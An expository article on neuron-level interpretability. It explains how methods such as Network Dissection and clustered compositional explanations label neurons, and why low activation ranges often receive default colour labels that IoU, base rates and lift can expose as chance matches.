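# Neuron activation ranges that match no concept, and how explanation methods should treat them

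## How a neuron is given a concept label

Neuron explanation is a branch of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what trained neural networks compute internally. Its methods give each neuron a short human-readable label, such as *dog* or *water*, usually based only on the inputs that activate it most strongly. In the rest of its activation range, the neuron may match no concept on the method's list, or only concepts so broad that a random signal would match them too. Activations in these ranges could be noise, or they could represent something that isn't on the list.

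### Neurons, activation maps and concept masks

A neuron is one calculation inside a network. It multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give an example with inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, whose products add up to 0.666. Their function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so this neuron's activation is 0.666. A neighbouring neuron with the same inputs and weights of −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92 has a sum of about −3.02, so its activation is 0.

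A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small set of weights at each place in the image, producing a grid of activations called an activation map. Feucht and Bau note that researchers disagree on terms, and that some call the whole map a channel and reserve "neuron" for a single position in it. Most work on labelling counts the whole channel as one neuron. "Unit" is a broader term, which *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses for any part of a network that yields a single number per input, including a weighted combination of neurons.

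To label a neuron, researchers need a probing dataset, a collection of inputs whose contents they already know. It need not be the network's training data. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) combined five existing image collections into a probing dataset called Broden. It has 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Each concept has a mask for each image, a grid of ones and zeros with ones where the concept is present. Masks can overlap, so a pixel on a black cat's leg belongs to *cat*, *leg* and *black* at once.

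Some concepts occur far more often than others. In Broden, an average colour has 59,250 sample images and an average scene has 38. A concept's base rate is how often it occurs in the probing dataset, regardless of the neuron's activations, and a concept with a high base rate will coincide with many activations by chance.

### Network Dissection

Bau and colleagues score each neuron as if it were an image segmentation model, which marks the pixels that belong to a concept.

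1. They run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation map. The network needs no further training.
2. They pool the neuron's activations from every place in every image and find the threshold *t* for which P(activation > *t*) = 0.005. Only the top 0.5% count as "active".
3. They enlarge each activation map to the size of the concept masks, filling in the values between grid points by interpolation, and turn it into a mask of its own: one where the value reaches *t*, zero elsewhere.
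4. They compare this mask with the masks of every concept by intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both masks divided by the number in either. The counts run over the whole dataset, leaving out images that have no label of the concept's category.
5. They keep the concept with the highest IoU as the label, and call the neuron a detector for it if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

Step 2 sets a separate threshold for each neuron, so even a neuron whose activations are weak everywhere has a top 0.5%. The search in step 5 therefore still returns a best concept for it, and that concept becomes the neuron's published label unless the cut-off excludes it.

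The cut-off is also low. If a neuron's mask and a concept's masks cover equally many pixels, an IoU of 0.04 means that the overlap is just under 8% of the pixels in each. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off changes how many neurons count as detectors but not how the networks rank. The cut-off matters a good deal, however, for deciding whether a particular neuron matches a concept.

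Bau and colleagues had human raters check the labels for a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise places. Raters saw fifteen images per neuron, with the most active regions highlighted, and said whether a given phrase described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, they confirmed an existing human-written description for 194 of the 256 neurons. For those 194, raters accepted 71% of the labels from Network Dissection and, in a second round, 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account that uses the same cut-off, groups the neurons by type of concept. Objects account for 114 of the 194 neurons in the last layer, and colours for 36 of the 57 interpretable neurons in the first.

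Bau and colleagues also ran an experiment that helps show whether single neurons are worth labelling. They replaced the 256 neurons of that last layer with 256 random mixtures of them, using a rotation that preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so individual neurons in this layer match human concepts much better than random mixtures do.

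### Formulas in place of single concepts

The best single-word label for a neuron can still fit it poorly. Network Dissection labeled one neuron in a scene-recognition network *bullring*, with an IoU of 0.05. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allowed labels to be logical formulas, and the same neuron's label became *bullring OR pitch OR volleyball court*, plus several more sports grounds, with football fields excluded. Its IoU rose to 0.17. The neuron responds to sports fields in general, and *bullring* was the closest single concept in the list.

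Formulas are scored the same way as single concepts, because a formula also has a mask. OR takes the pixels in either of two masks, AND takes those in both, and NOT takes those outside a mask. So *(water OR river) AND NOT blue*, another label from their paper, marks the water or river pixels that aren't blue.

The search is much larger when labels can be formulas that combine concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, calculate that trying every formula in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Mu and Andreas use beam search instead. They score the single concepts and keep the ten best, then use the logical operators to extend each of these with further concepts. They score the results, keep the ten best again, and repeat until the formulas reach a maximum length. Beam search can miss a good formula if its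 first few terms score too low to be kept. La Rosa and Gilpin devised a search that is guaranteed to find the best formula, and found that beam search had missed it for 10–40% of explanations when concepts overlap.

Mu and Andreas tested the method on the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, another image network, with the same top 0.5% threshold. Average IoU was 0.059 for single concepts and 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Part of this gain arises because a longer formula has more chances to fit. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) warn in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* that length alone can inflate the score.

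Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 of the neurons by eye. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts and that 31% responded to at least some unrelated ones. Some neurons in the meaningful group have formulas whose concepts seem unrelated. For example, the neuron with the formula *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape* detects vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

Even when each formula combines ten concepts, the average IoU is about 0.1, so most of the mismatch remains. Mu and Andreas suggest that it could come from noisy activations, neuron errors, or concepts missing from Broden, but their data are not enough to distinguish these causes.

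Mu and Andreas applied the approach to text, using a network that judges whether one sentence contradicts another, with words and parts of speech as concepts. For this network they counted any activation above zero as active, so the top 0.5% cutoff is a convention of the image work and not part of the method.

### Scoring a label by hand

Suppose a neuron's activations at ten positions are 9.1, 8.4, 7.9, 6.5, 2.2, 1.8, 0.9, 0.4, 0 and 0. Ten positions are too few to take the top 0.5%, so let the threshold be 6. An activation range is any interval of a neuron's activation values, and positions 1 to 4 lie in the range above 6.

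Suppose the concept *dog* is present at positions 1, 2, 3, 5 and 6. Three positions are in both the range and the concept, and six are in at least one of them, so the IoU is 3/6 = 0.50. Activation coverage is the share of the range's positions where the concept is present, here 3/4 = 0.75. Detection accuracy is the share of the concept's positions that are in the range, here 3/5 = 0.60.

| Label | Positions with the label | In both | In either | IoU | Activation coverage | Detection accuracy |
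|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| *cat* | 4, 7 | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| *kitchen* | 5, 6, 8 | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *brown* | all but 7 | 4 | 9 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| *dog AND NOT kitchen* | 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| *(dog AND NOT kitchen) OR cat* | 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Network Dissection would label this neuron *dog*. A beam search would extend the label to *dog AND NOT kitchen* and then add *cat*. *Brown* has perfect activation coverage, but it covers nine out of ten positions, so four positions drawn at random would have a coverage of 0.9 on average. Its IoU is also nearly as high as that of *dog*.

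The three measures are tied together by a simple identity:

1/IoU = 1/(activation coverage) + 1/(detection accuracy) − 1

For *dog* this gives 1.33 + 1.67 − 1 = 2, so the IoU is 1/2 = 0.50. IoU can therefore never exceed the smaller of the other two measures. A low IoU could mean that the label doesn't cover most of the neuron's activity, or that the neuron is inactive on most of the concept. The other two measures distinguish these cases.

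Real neurons score well below the toy one. In the last layer of ResNet-18, La Rosa and colleagues measured an average activation coverage of 0.14 and detection accuracy of 0.15 for labels from Network Dissection. Formulas of three concepts reached a coverage of 0.15 and an accuracy of 0.18. So even among the top 0.5% of activations, which the label is supposed to explain, about six in seven fall outside the named concept on average.

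The original papers call these measures precision and recall, but authors disagree about which is which. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this to two ways of framing the task. Activation coverage is recall and detection accuracy is precision when the concept is used to predict the neuron's activity, and the names are swapped when the neuron is used to detect the concept. Each usage is correct within its own framing, so "activation coverage" and "detection accuracy" are the safer terms.

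Oikarinen and colleagues also show why neither activation coverage nor detection accuracy is enough on its own. Their example is a neuron that is active on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Activation coverage is 1 for both *pet* and *animal*, which is too broad, while detection accuracy is 1 for *pet* and for *dog* and *cat*, which are too narrow. Of the three metrics, only IoU scores *pet* higher than the other concepts.

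### Labels written by a language model

Researchers often have one language model label the neurons of another, with no fixed list of concepts. The best-known version is from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), and *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes its steps. The researchers run 50,000 pieces of text through the network and pick the 20 on which the neuron is most active. GPT-4 receives these texts, along with the activation on each token (a word or piece of a word), and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. Another model then predicts the neuron's activations on other text from the description alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and true activations. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Just over 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or more, and the vast majority scored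 poorly. Recent work follows the same pattern. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), the labeling model receives documents listed from the most to the least strongly activating, and in *ADAG* (2026) it has to identify the features of a text that make the neuron "strongly activate".

### When neurons and concepts do not pair off

All these procedures work best if each neuron stands for one concept, and researchers have several terms for the ways this can fail. A polysemantic neuron activates strongly for two or more concepts that a person would consider unrelated. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also requires that changing those activations changes the network's behaviour with respect to each concept.

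In superposition, a term from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that overlaps with others. Reading off one feature therefore also picks up traces of others, which is called interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes interference as the central obstacle to recovering the features.

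In a distributed code, many neurons together carry information that none of them carries alone. The idea goes back at least to Geoffrey Hinton's 1986 work, and Bau and colleagues expected to find some distributed coding in the inner layers of their networks.

A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called latents, only a few of which are nonzero for any input. Each latent has its own direction in the layer's activation space. Researchers often label latents instead of neurons, hoping that latents match single concepts more closely than neurons do.

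Whichever unit researchers label, they tend to start from its strongest activations. If they set the threshold at the top 0.5%, they treat the other 99.5% of a neuron's activations as zero, even those just below the threshold, although the next layer receives the actual values. The scoring does not require them to ignore these lower activations. La Rosa and colleagues replace the single threshold with a lower and an upper bound, which makes it possible to look for the best label in any part of the range and to check whether activations below the top 0.5% match concepts of their own or none at all.

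## What it means for an activation range to have no concept

When no label fits an activation range, researchers tend to call the range uninterpretable, a word that can stand for any of four claims:

- No match above chance: no label that the search can build overlaps the range more than it would overlap randomly chosen positions.
- Default label: the best label is one that the search would also return for a random signal.
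- Unnamed regularity: the inputs in the range have something in common, but nobody has a word for it.
- No regularity: the inputs in the range have nothing in common.

Claims about chance and default labels concern the result of a search. That result can change with the images, the list of concepts or the permitted length of a formula, even though the network stays the same. Whether a regularity exists depends only on the network and its inputs, and a failed search doesn't prove that there is none.

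A trained network normally gives the same activation each time it receives the same image, so every activation follows a rule, the network's own arithmetic. "No regularity" must therefore mean that no description much simpler than this arithmetic would let anyone predict which new inputs land in the range.

### Clustered Compositional Explanations

Much of the evidence about such ranges comes from Clustered Compositional Explanations, which La Rosa and colleagues introduced in 2023. This method gives each neuron five labels instead of one.

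1. They run the annotated images through the network, record the neuron's activation at every position and set the zeros aside.
2. They sort the remaining values into five groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that tries to keep each value close to its group's average. Since the values lie on a line, the groups are five neighbouring intervals. The smallest and largest values in a group become the bounds of an activation range.
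3. For each range they make a mask, with ones where the activation lies between the two bounds.
4. A beam search looks for the formula of up to three concepts with the highest IoU against that mask. It keeps the ten best single concepts at first and the five best formulas after that.

La Rosa and colleagues preferred clustering to fixed percentiles because a percentile boundary can split the activations for a single concept. Each part then overlaps the concept only partially, so the search may miss the concept. They chose five clusters because using more mostly repeated the same labels.

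Five searches per neuron would have been slow, since one search took about an hour. A faster version estimates each formula's IoU from the sizes of the masks and from rectangles drawn around and inside them. The estimate is never lower than the true IoU, so the search can safely skip any formula whose estimate is below the best score so far. On average, it computed the exact IoU of 129 formulas per neuron instead of 39,656 and took less than two minutes.

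### Default labels and the untrained network

The main experiments used the last layer of a ResNet18 trained to recognise places, with images and annotations from Ade20K, which is part of Broden. The labels for the two lowest ranges looked odd. Many were unions of colours, such as *Black OR Blue OR Grey*, or of colours and something very common, such as *Black OR Blue OR Sky*, and the same few labels recurred across many neurons.

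To find out why, La Rosa and colleagues ran the method on untrained networks, whose weights are still random numbers. Every range, including the highest, got labels of this kind. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search settles on when activations are random. They call a range with such a label unspecialized. La Rosa (2024), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods*, specifies that a range is unspecialized only if its whole formula is a default label.

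They then counted unspecialized ranges for 128 randomly chosen neurons in ResNet18 and in DenseNet161, another image network. They also counted weakly specialized ranges, whose formulas are only partly default.

| Range | ResNet18: unspecialized | Weakly specialized | Average IoU | DenseNet161: unspecialized | Weakly specialized | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 93% | 0% | 0.27 | 5% | 5% | 0.14 |
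| 2 | 37% | 3% | 0.15 | 60% | 12% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1% | 1% | 0.12 | 95% | 2% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0% | 1% | 0.10 | 30% | 17% | 0.20 |
| 5 (highest) | 0% | 0% | 0.09 | 5% | 2% | 0.11 |

In both networks, the default labels are concentrated in the range nearest zero. For the ResNet18 layer this is the lowest range, because the layer ends in a ReLU and its activations can't be negative. The DenseNet161 layer has no ReLU, and its values near zero fall in the middle range. Its lowest ranges contain the most negative activations, and 95% of them have a label that isn't simply a default. Default labels are therefore linked to how close activations are to zero rather than how low they are.

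### Why default labels score so well

Default labels also have the highest IoU. In ResNet18's lowest range, the average IoU is 0.27, which is three times the average in the highest range and nearly seven times Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04. Anyone who relied on that cut-off would report *Black OR Blue OR Grey* as a successful detection.

The arithmetic of IoU explains this. Suppose a range contains a share *r* of all positions and a label covers a share *b*, which is its base rate. If the two are unrelated, they coincide at a share *rb* of the positions, and the expected score is

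IoU = *rb* / (*r* + *b* − *rb*)

For any given range, this number rises with *b*, so the label with the largest area wins. As an illustration, suppose that an object covers 1% of positions and that three colours cover 20% each, without overlapping. A random range would then have these expected scores:

| Label | Base rate | IoU if the range holds 30% of positions | IoU if it holds 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
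| One object | 1% | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| One colour | 20% | 0.14 | 0.005 |
| Two colours | 40% | 0.21 | 0.005 |
| Three colours | 60% | 0.25 | 0.005 |

So a random range is assigned as many of the most common colours as the formula can hold. La Rosa gives much the same reason for a search that maximizes activation coverage. Scene concepts fill whole images but occur in few of them, while the common colours appear often and cover large areas.

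The expected IoU of a random range can also never exceed *r*. For the top 0.5% of activations this ceiling is 0.005, and a cut-off of 0.04 is eight times as high. For a range that holds 30% of the positions, chance alone gives 0.25, and the same cut-off tests nothing. (The winning score will be slightly higher than these averages, because the search picks the best of many candidates.)

If a range and its label are unrelated, activation coverage equals the label's base rate. It should then be similar for every neuron with the same default label, whatever the network. La Rosa and colleagues' scores fit this well. In the lowest range, nearest zero, average coverage was 0.54 in ResNet18, 0.57 in AlexNet and 0.55 in DenseNet161, with standard deviations of 0.03 or less. In ResNet18's highest range, it was 0.22 with a standard deviation of 0.15, so coverage varied much more between neurons there.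 VGG-16 fits the pattern less well, with average coverage of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.13 in its lowest range. In the other three networks, most labels near zero are probably default labels and do no better than chance.

In their work on optimal formulas, La Rosa and Gilpin distinguish two kinds of failure: neurons whose best IoU is below 0.04, and neurons for which the search settles on a default label. In both cases the candidate formulas have almost the same score, so the search can rule out few of them and becomes much slower. They suggest skipping the search for the optimal formula for such neurons. A near tie also makes the winning label less informative, since slightly different images could have produced a different one.

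### How the verdict depends on the images and the list

The default label changes with the concept set. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, let users type in any list of concepts, which a segmentation model then marks in the images. They compared these masks with human annotations on the same ResNet18 neurons, using Ade20K's own list of classes, which has no colours. In the lowest range, the search tended to settle on *building* with human masks and on *person* with masks from their main segmentation model. A different segmentation model added a *background* category, and the average IoU in that range dropped to 0.11, compared with 0.20 to 0.23 for the other sources of masks.

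A longer list of concepts raises average IoU for the strongest activations but not for the weakest. With human masks and the usual Ade20K classes, average IoU across 512 neurons was 0.070 in the highest range and 0.219 in the lowest. With an extended list of 847 classes, the figures were 0.098 and 0.218, but these cover a random 50 neurons, so the comparison is a little rough. Still, it suggests that a shortage of names for objects isn't the main reason for the default labels near zero. Added concepts can improve the labels of individual neurons. When La Rosa and Gilpin added *shop* and *shop window* to the list, both entered the label of a neuron previously labeled *trade name*, and its IoU rose.

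The choice of images can also cause the opposite error, a convincing label for a concept that the network never learned. La Rosa and Gilpin used everyday scenes from Ade20K to test a network trained on CUB, a collection of bird photographs. In the highest activation range, the best-fitting labels included two objects that do not occur in CUB, *pool table* (IoU 0.33) and *car* (IoU 0.22).

They also tested this network on bird photographs, using a segmentation model limited to a fixed list of everyday concepts. The highest range then got labels such as *bird* and *animal*, with an average activation coverage of 0.67 and a detection accuracy of 0.03. In bird photographs, *bird* fits almost any activity, much as the common colours do in Broden. Whether a label is a default therefore depends on its base rate in the images used, so a fixed list of suspicious labels is not enough to identify defaults.

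Formula length matters for the same reason. In the example above, a one-term formula gives a random range one colour and a three-term formula gives it three, which raises its IoU from 0.14 to 0.25. In their work on optimal search, La Rosa and Gilpin note that their estimate of the highest attainable IoU would approach 1 if formulas could be any length. A score can therefore be compared with chance only if the search allowed formulas of the same length for the random signal.

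### Weakly specialized ranges and progressive specialization

In a weakly specialized range, the formula begins with default concepts and ends with a different one. Such ranges are rare in ResNet18 and reach at most 17% in DenseNet161, mainly next to the unspecialized ranges. La Rosa and colleagues suspect that the clustering may put a few activations on the wrong side of a boundary, which adds a stray concept to the neighbouring range's label.

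A default label can also hide a small concept because of how IoU is calculated. The random range that holds 30% of positions has an IoU of 0.21 with two colours in its formula, and a third colour would raise this to 0.25. If the range also contained every instance of an object that covers 1% of positions, and the two colours covered none of it, adding the object would raise the IoU only to 0.22, so the search would pick the third colour. The object would have to cover more than 2.5% of all positions, about a twelfth of the range, to enter the label instead. An unspecialized range may therefore contain every instance of a concept that is too small to enter a three-term formula.

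La Rosa and colleagues also describe progressive specialization, which they saw in layers with a ReLU. Lower activations match general concepts such as buildings or sky, and higher ones match more specific and complex objects. In one neuron, successive ranges match streets in more and more specific contexts. The pattern also appears within images, where the lower activations tend to surround the object that the higher ones fall on.

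Part of this spatial pattern may come from the interpolation that enlarges the activation map. It always produces intermediate values between a high value and a low neighbour, so each peak is surrounded by them whatever the neuron responds to. But interpolation can't explain why the labels become more specific.

Progressive specialization makes it hard to tell a general concept from a default label. In the 2023 results, *building* is an example of a general concept that lower activations match. In the open-vocabulary results, where the list has no colours, La Rosa and Gilpin treat *building* as an uninformative label for ranges that match nothing. Both readings may be right for their own set-up, but to tell which one applies, one would have to compare the label's overlap to its base rate.

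### Three hard cases

A neuron that really detects dark colours would get a label such as *Black OR Grey OR Brown* and count as unspecialized. Such neurons are plausible, given the many colour detectors in AlexNet's first layer. The untrained-network control compares only labels, so it can't distinguish the detector from a random range with the same label, but their scores differ. If the three colours cover 60% of positions and the detector's range lies wholly within them, its activation coverage is 1.00 and its IoU is 0.50, compared with 0.60 and 0.25 for the random range. Coverage is nearly constant in the ranges near zero, so it is unlikely that many of those neurons are hidden colour detectors, at least in the last layers that La Rosa and colleagues studied.

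La Rosa and colleagues define an unspecialized range as one in which neurons either recognise no specific concept or "purposely ignore" the concepts there. Suppose training has produced a dog detector that stays near zero on everything else. Its weak activations then clearly mean *not dog*, and later layers may rely on that information.

The search can't return that label. As La Rosa and Gilpin point out, its operators never include a position where all the concepts in the formula are absent, so NOT has to follow a concept that is present, as in *Black AND NOT dog*. Allowing *NOT dog* alone would hardly help, because overlap with a very common condition is almost no evidence that the neuron responds to it. If dogs cover 1% of positions and the range holds 30%, all of them without dogs, the IoU of *NOT dog* is 0.303, while a random range of that size would score 0.299. Changing the activations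 may be more informative. When La Rosa and colleagues masked ResNet18's lowest range, some predictions changed.

The hardest case is a concept that only the network has. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different instances or contexts. They treat human interpretability as a property of only some concepts, so a range can have a concept that no label could describe. They call the study of such machine-specific concepts underexplored.

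*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) discusses Freiesleben's argument that research on adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a network fail) points to both human and non-human concepts in networks. It is an open question whether people could understand the non-human concepts even in principle. The paper also adopts a strict standard under which a network has a human concept only if something in the network is active when the concept is present and also plays the concept's role in the computation. A similar standard seems reasonable for concepts without a name, so a recurring pattern in an activation range would not count as a concept if the rest of the network did not use it.

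*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) has a milder example, in which the network's concept is close to a human one. It tests whether latents from 36 sparse autoencoders stand for tokens that begin with each of the 26 letters of the alphabet. Only 5% of the 936 pairs came close to a match. In 55%, the latent covered nearly all of the letter's tokens, but its full set of tokens was 2.7 times as large. Most of the extra tokens had the letter near the start, such as in second place.

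The latent's concept is thus roughly "this letter near the start". If scored against the first letter alone, the latent would have an IoU of about 0.36 and look like a mediocre detector with many errors. The same paper notes that whether a unit appears polysemantic also depends on which human concepts one compares it with. The latent's concept was only missing from the list, since it is easy to put into words after looking at the extra tokens. Such inspection would also fail for a concept with no human description, and researchers would need another way to show that the inputs belong together.

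### From a default label to random activations

A default label means that the search found no specific concept from its list in those ranges. This is not enough to infer that the activations are random, even though random activations lead to default labels. La Rosa comes close to making that inference in describing unspecialized activations as ones that cannot be linked to specific behaviours and are less important than the rest.

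The inference fails because very different ranges can get the same label. Suppose a range holds 30% of all positions and coincides exactly with an unnamed texture that is equally common in every colour. Three colours that together cover 60% of positions then overlap the range at 18% of positions, which gives an IoU of 0.25. A random range of the same size has the same label and the same expected IoU, so a researcher could not use either to distinguish the range that matches the texture from the random one.

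The control has a further limit, because an untrained network's activations aren't random. Its weights are random, but they stay fixed across images, so similar patches tend to produce similar activations. A neuron whose random weights happen to favour bright patches will respond to brightness in every image. Some of the colour labels on untrained networks may therefore reflect a real sensitivity to colour that doesn't come from training. Shuffling a trained neuron's activations among positions would break every link between activation and image, and could show what the search returns for pure noise. The untrained network removes only the effects of training, so it is the right comparison for testing whether a range's label reflects something the network learned.

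## How thresholds, quantiles and search settings change the verdict

Whether a range appears to match a concept depends on settings the researcher chooses, even when the network, images and concept list stay the same. These settings include the width of the range, the score a label has to reach and how thorough the search is. The width limits how high each label can score, whatever the activations are.

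### The highest IoU that a label can reach

As before, let the range hold a share *r* of all positions and let the label cover a share *b*. The overlap between the two can't be larger than the smaller one, and their union can't be smaller than the larger one. So

IoU ≤ min(*r*, *b*) / max(*r*, *b*)

The same cut-off admits different concepts in different activation ranges, because the sizes of the label and the range limit their intersection over union (IoU). IoU is highest when one mask lies entirely inside the other, and it then equals the smaller mask's size divided by the larger's. For the top 0.5% of activations, a label that covers more than 12.5% of positions can't reach Network Dissection's cut-off of 0.04, even if every strong activation falls on the label, since 0.005/0.125 = 0.04. A label that covers less than 0.02% of positions can't reach it either, even if the range contains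 every instance of the label. In a range that holds 34% of positions, no label is too large to pass, but any label that covers less than about 1.4% of positions is too small.

Colours score low when only the top 0.5% of activations count. Bau and colleagues gave every pixel in Broden one of eleven colour names, so an average colour covers 9% of pixels and can reach an IoU of at most 0.055. A neuron whose strong activations all fell on such a colour would only just count as a detector. This may be one reason why raters accepted so few of the method's labels in AlexNet's first layer, where many neurons respond to colours. Bau and colleagues attribute the low acceptance to Broden's limited choice of colours and textures.

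Applying the formula to Network Dissection requires measuring *r* and *b* on the same images as the IoU. For an object label, these are only the images with object annotations.

### What unrelated masks score

If the range and the label are unrelated, the expected IoU is *rb*/(*r* + *b* − *rb*), as derived earlier. In biology, IoU is known as the Jaccard index, and *Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* proves that this value is exact if positions are independent. Neighbouring pixels are not independent, so the formula is an approximation for real masks.

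Unrelated masks score 0.26 when *r* = 0.34 and *b* = 0.54, but only 0.005 with the same label and *r* = 0.005. Masks larger than those in the first case can score high enough by chance to look like a very good match. *A better index for analysis of co-occurrence and similarity* gives the example of two unrelated sets containing 67 and 65 of 100 items, whose Jaccard index is typically about 0.5.

IoUs from ranges of different sizes can't be compared. In La Rosa and colleagues' results for ResNet18, the average IoU is 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. Unrelated masks could produce the same pattern, so the difference doesn't show that labels fit three times as well near zero.

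The example doesn't show that the observed IoU of 0.27 is due to chance. The shares it uses, 0.34 and 0.54, are the lowest range's average detection accuracy and activation coverage. Putting them into the chance formula returns roughly the observed IoU whether or not the masks are related, because the formula has the same form as the identity that links IoU to detection accuracy and activation coverage, with *r* and *b* in their respective places. Testing for chance requires the actual values of *r* and *b*, which the published averages don't include.

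### Lift

Lift is a fairer comparison. It is activation coverage divided by the label's base rate, or how many times as often the label occurs in the range as in the whole dataset. It also equals detection accuracy divided by *r*. Unrelated masks have an expected lift of 1, whatever their sizes.

For the neuron scored by hand earlier, whose range held four of ten positions, lift changes the order of the labels:

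| Label | Base rate | Activation coverage | IoU | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dog* | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| *cat* | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| *brown* | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 1.1 |
| *dog AND NOT kitchen* | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.5 |
| *(dog AND NOT kitchen) OR cat* | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 2.0 |

*Brown* has nearly the same IoU as *dog*, but its lift is close to 1. Adding *cat* to the formula raises the IoU and lowers the lift.

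In ResNet18's lowest range, the lift is roughly 0.34/*r*, where *r* is the share of positions in the range. The lift is 1 if the range holds 34% of positions and 2 if it holds 17%, in which case the label covers 27% of positions. All three published scores are the same either way. Three colours of average frequency, out of eleven, would also cover 27%, so which lift is correct depends on how much more common than average the colours in the default labels are. A lift near 1 seems more likely, because the search favours common colours and coverage hardly varies between neurons.

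A later comparison by La Rosa and Gilpin supports the same conclusion. They labeled the lowest range with seven sources of masks: human annotations, a segmentation model with a fixed list of concepts, and five models that accept any list. Average activation coverage varied from 0.65 to 0.75 across sources, while detection accuracy stayed between 0.35 and 0.36. Unrelated masks would produce this pattern, because their detection accuracy equals *r*, which depends only on the neuron, while their coverage equals *b*, which depends on the masks. The pattern isn't proof, since masks with a constant lift above 1 would also produce it.

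The highest range, by contrast, has an average coverage of 0.22 and a detection accuracy of 0.18. Its lift would be 1 only if it contained 18% of all positions, and would be 9 if it contained 2%. These figures are rough because they combine averages over many neurons. Still, the highest range could easily have several times the lift, even with a third of the IoU.

Lift can undervalue common concepts and overvalue rare ones. It can't exceed 1/max(*r*, *b*), so a label that covers 54% of positions has a lift of at most 1.85, even if it fits perfectly. In the example above, a concept present only at position 1 would have a lift of 2.5, the same as the best formula. Lift is therefore most useful when reported with activation coverage and a count of positions.

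La Rosa and colleagues also list ImRoU, a corrected version of IoU that subtracts, separately for each image, the overlap that random activations would have with the label. A scene concept fills the whole image, so its overlap always equals the overlap expected by chance, and with the full correction it scores zero. ImRoU therefore measures whether a neuron is active in the right part of an image, and being active in the right images does not raise the neuron's score.

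### Widening the range

La Rosa and colleagues tested how the width of an activation range affects its label. They searched for formulas for 100 random neurons, using the top 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of activations, and then repeated the search with similar ranges starting just above zero. Wide ranges favoured colour labels, while narrow ranges favoured object labels.

They considered whether this could simply be an effect of mask size, and gave three reasons why size is not enough:

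- A wider range overlaps more of the small concepts too, and their IoU should approach 1 sooner than that of large concepts.
- Colours and objects have similar average areas, yet respond to the threshold in opposite ways.
- The highest and lowest activations give different categories of label, even when the ranges are equal in size.

The formulas contradict the first reason. Suppose a colour covers 9% of positions and an object covers 0.2%, slightly more than the average object would cover if Broden's 584 objects divided all the pixels among them.

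| Width of range | Object: highest possible IoU | Object: IoU if unrelated | Colour: highest possible IoU | Colour: IoU if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.40 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.002 | 0.11 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.56 | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 20% | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.45 | 0.07 |
| 50% | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

Widening the range can bring the object's detection accuracy close to 1 but not its IoU, because once the range contains the whole object, further widening only adds positions outside it. At the top 10%, a perfectly captured object has an IoU of only 0.02, while a colour unrelated to the neuron scores 0.05, so the search would choose the colour.

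The second reason seems to rely on the wrong measure of area. Objects can't have the same average share of the dataset as colours, because there are 584 objects and only eleven colours. The similar areas must therefore be measured only within the images where each concept occurs. IoU adds up pixels over the whole dataset, so it also depends on how many images contain the concept. In Broden, an average colour occurs in about 120 times as many images as an average object.

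The third reason is stronger, because the ceiling and the chance score depend only on *r* and *b* and so can't explain a difference between two ranges of the same size. (The ranges near zero leave out exact zeros, so whether the sizes match depends on how one counts the quantiles.) Such a difference suggests that strong and weak activations relate to concepts differently. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that neurons recognise different concepts at different activation levels. But the sweep would look the same if strong activations matched concepts and weak ones matched nothing, since the most common labels would then score highest for the weak ones.

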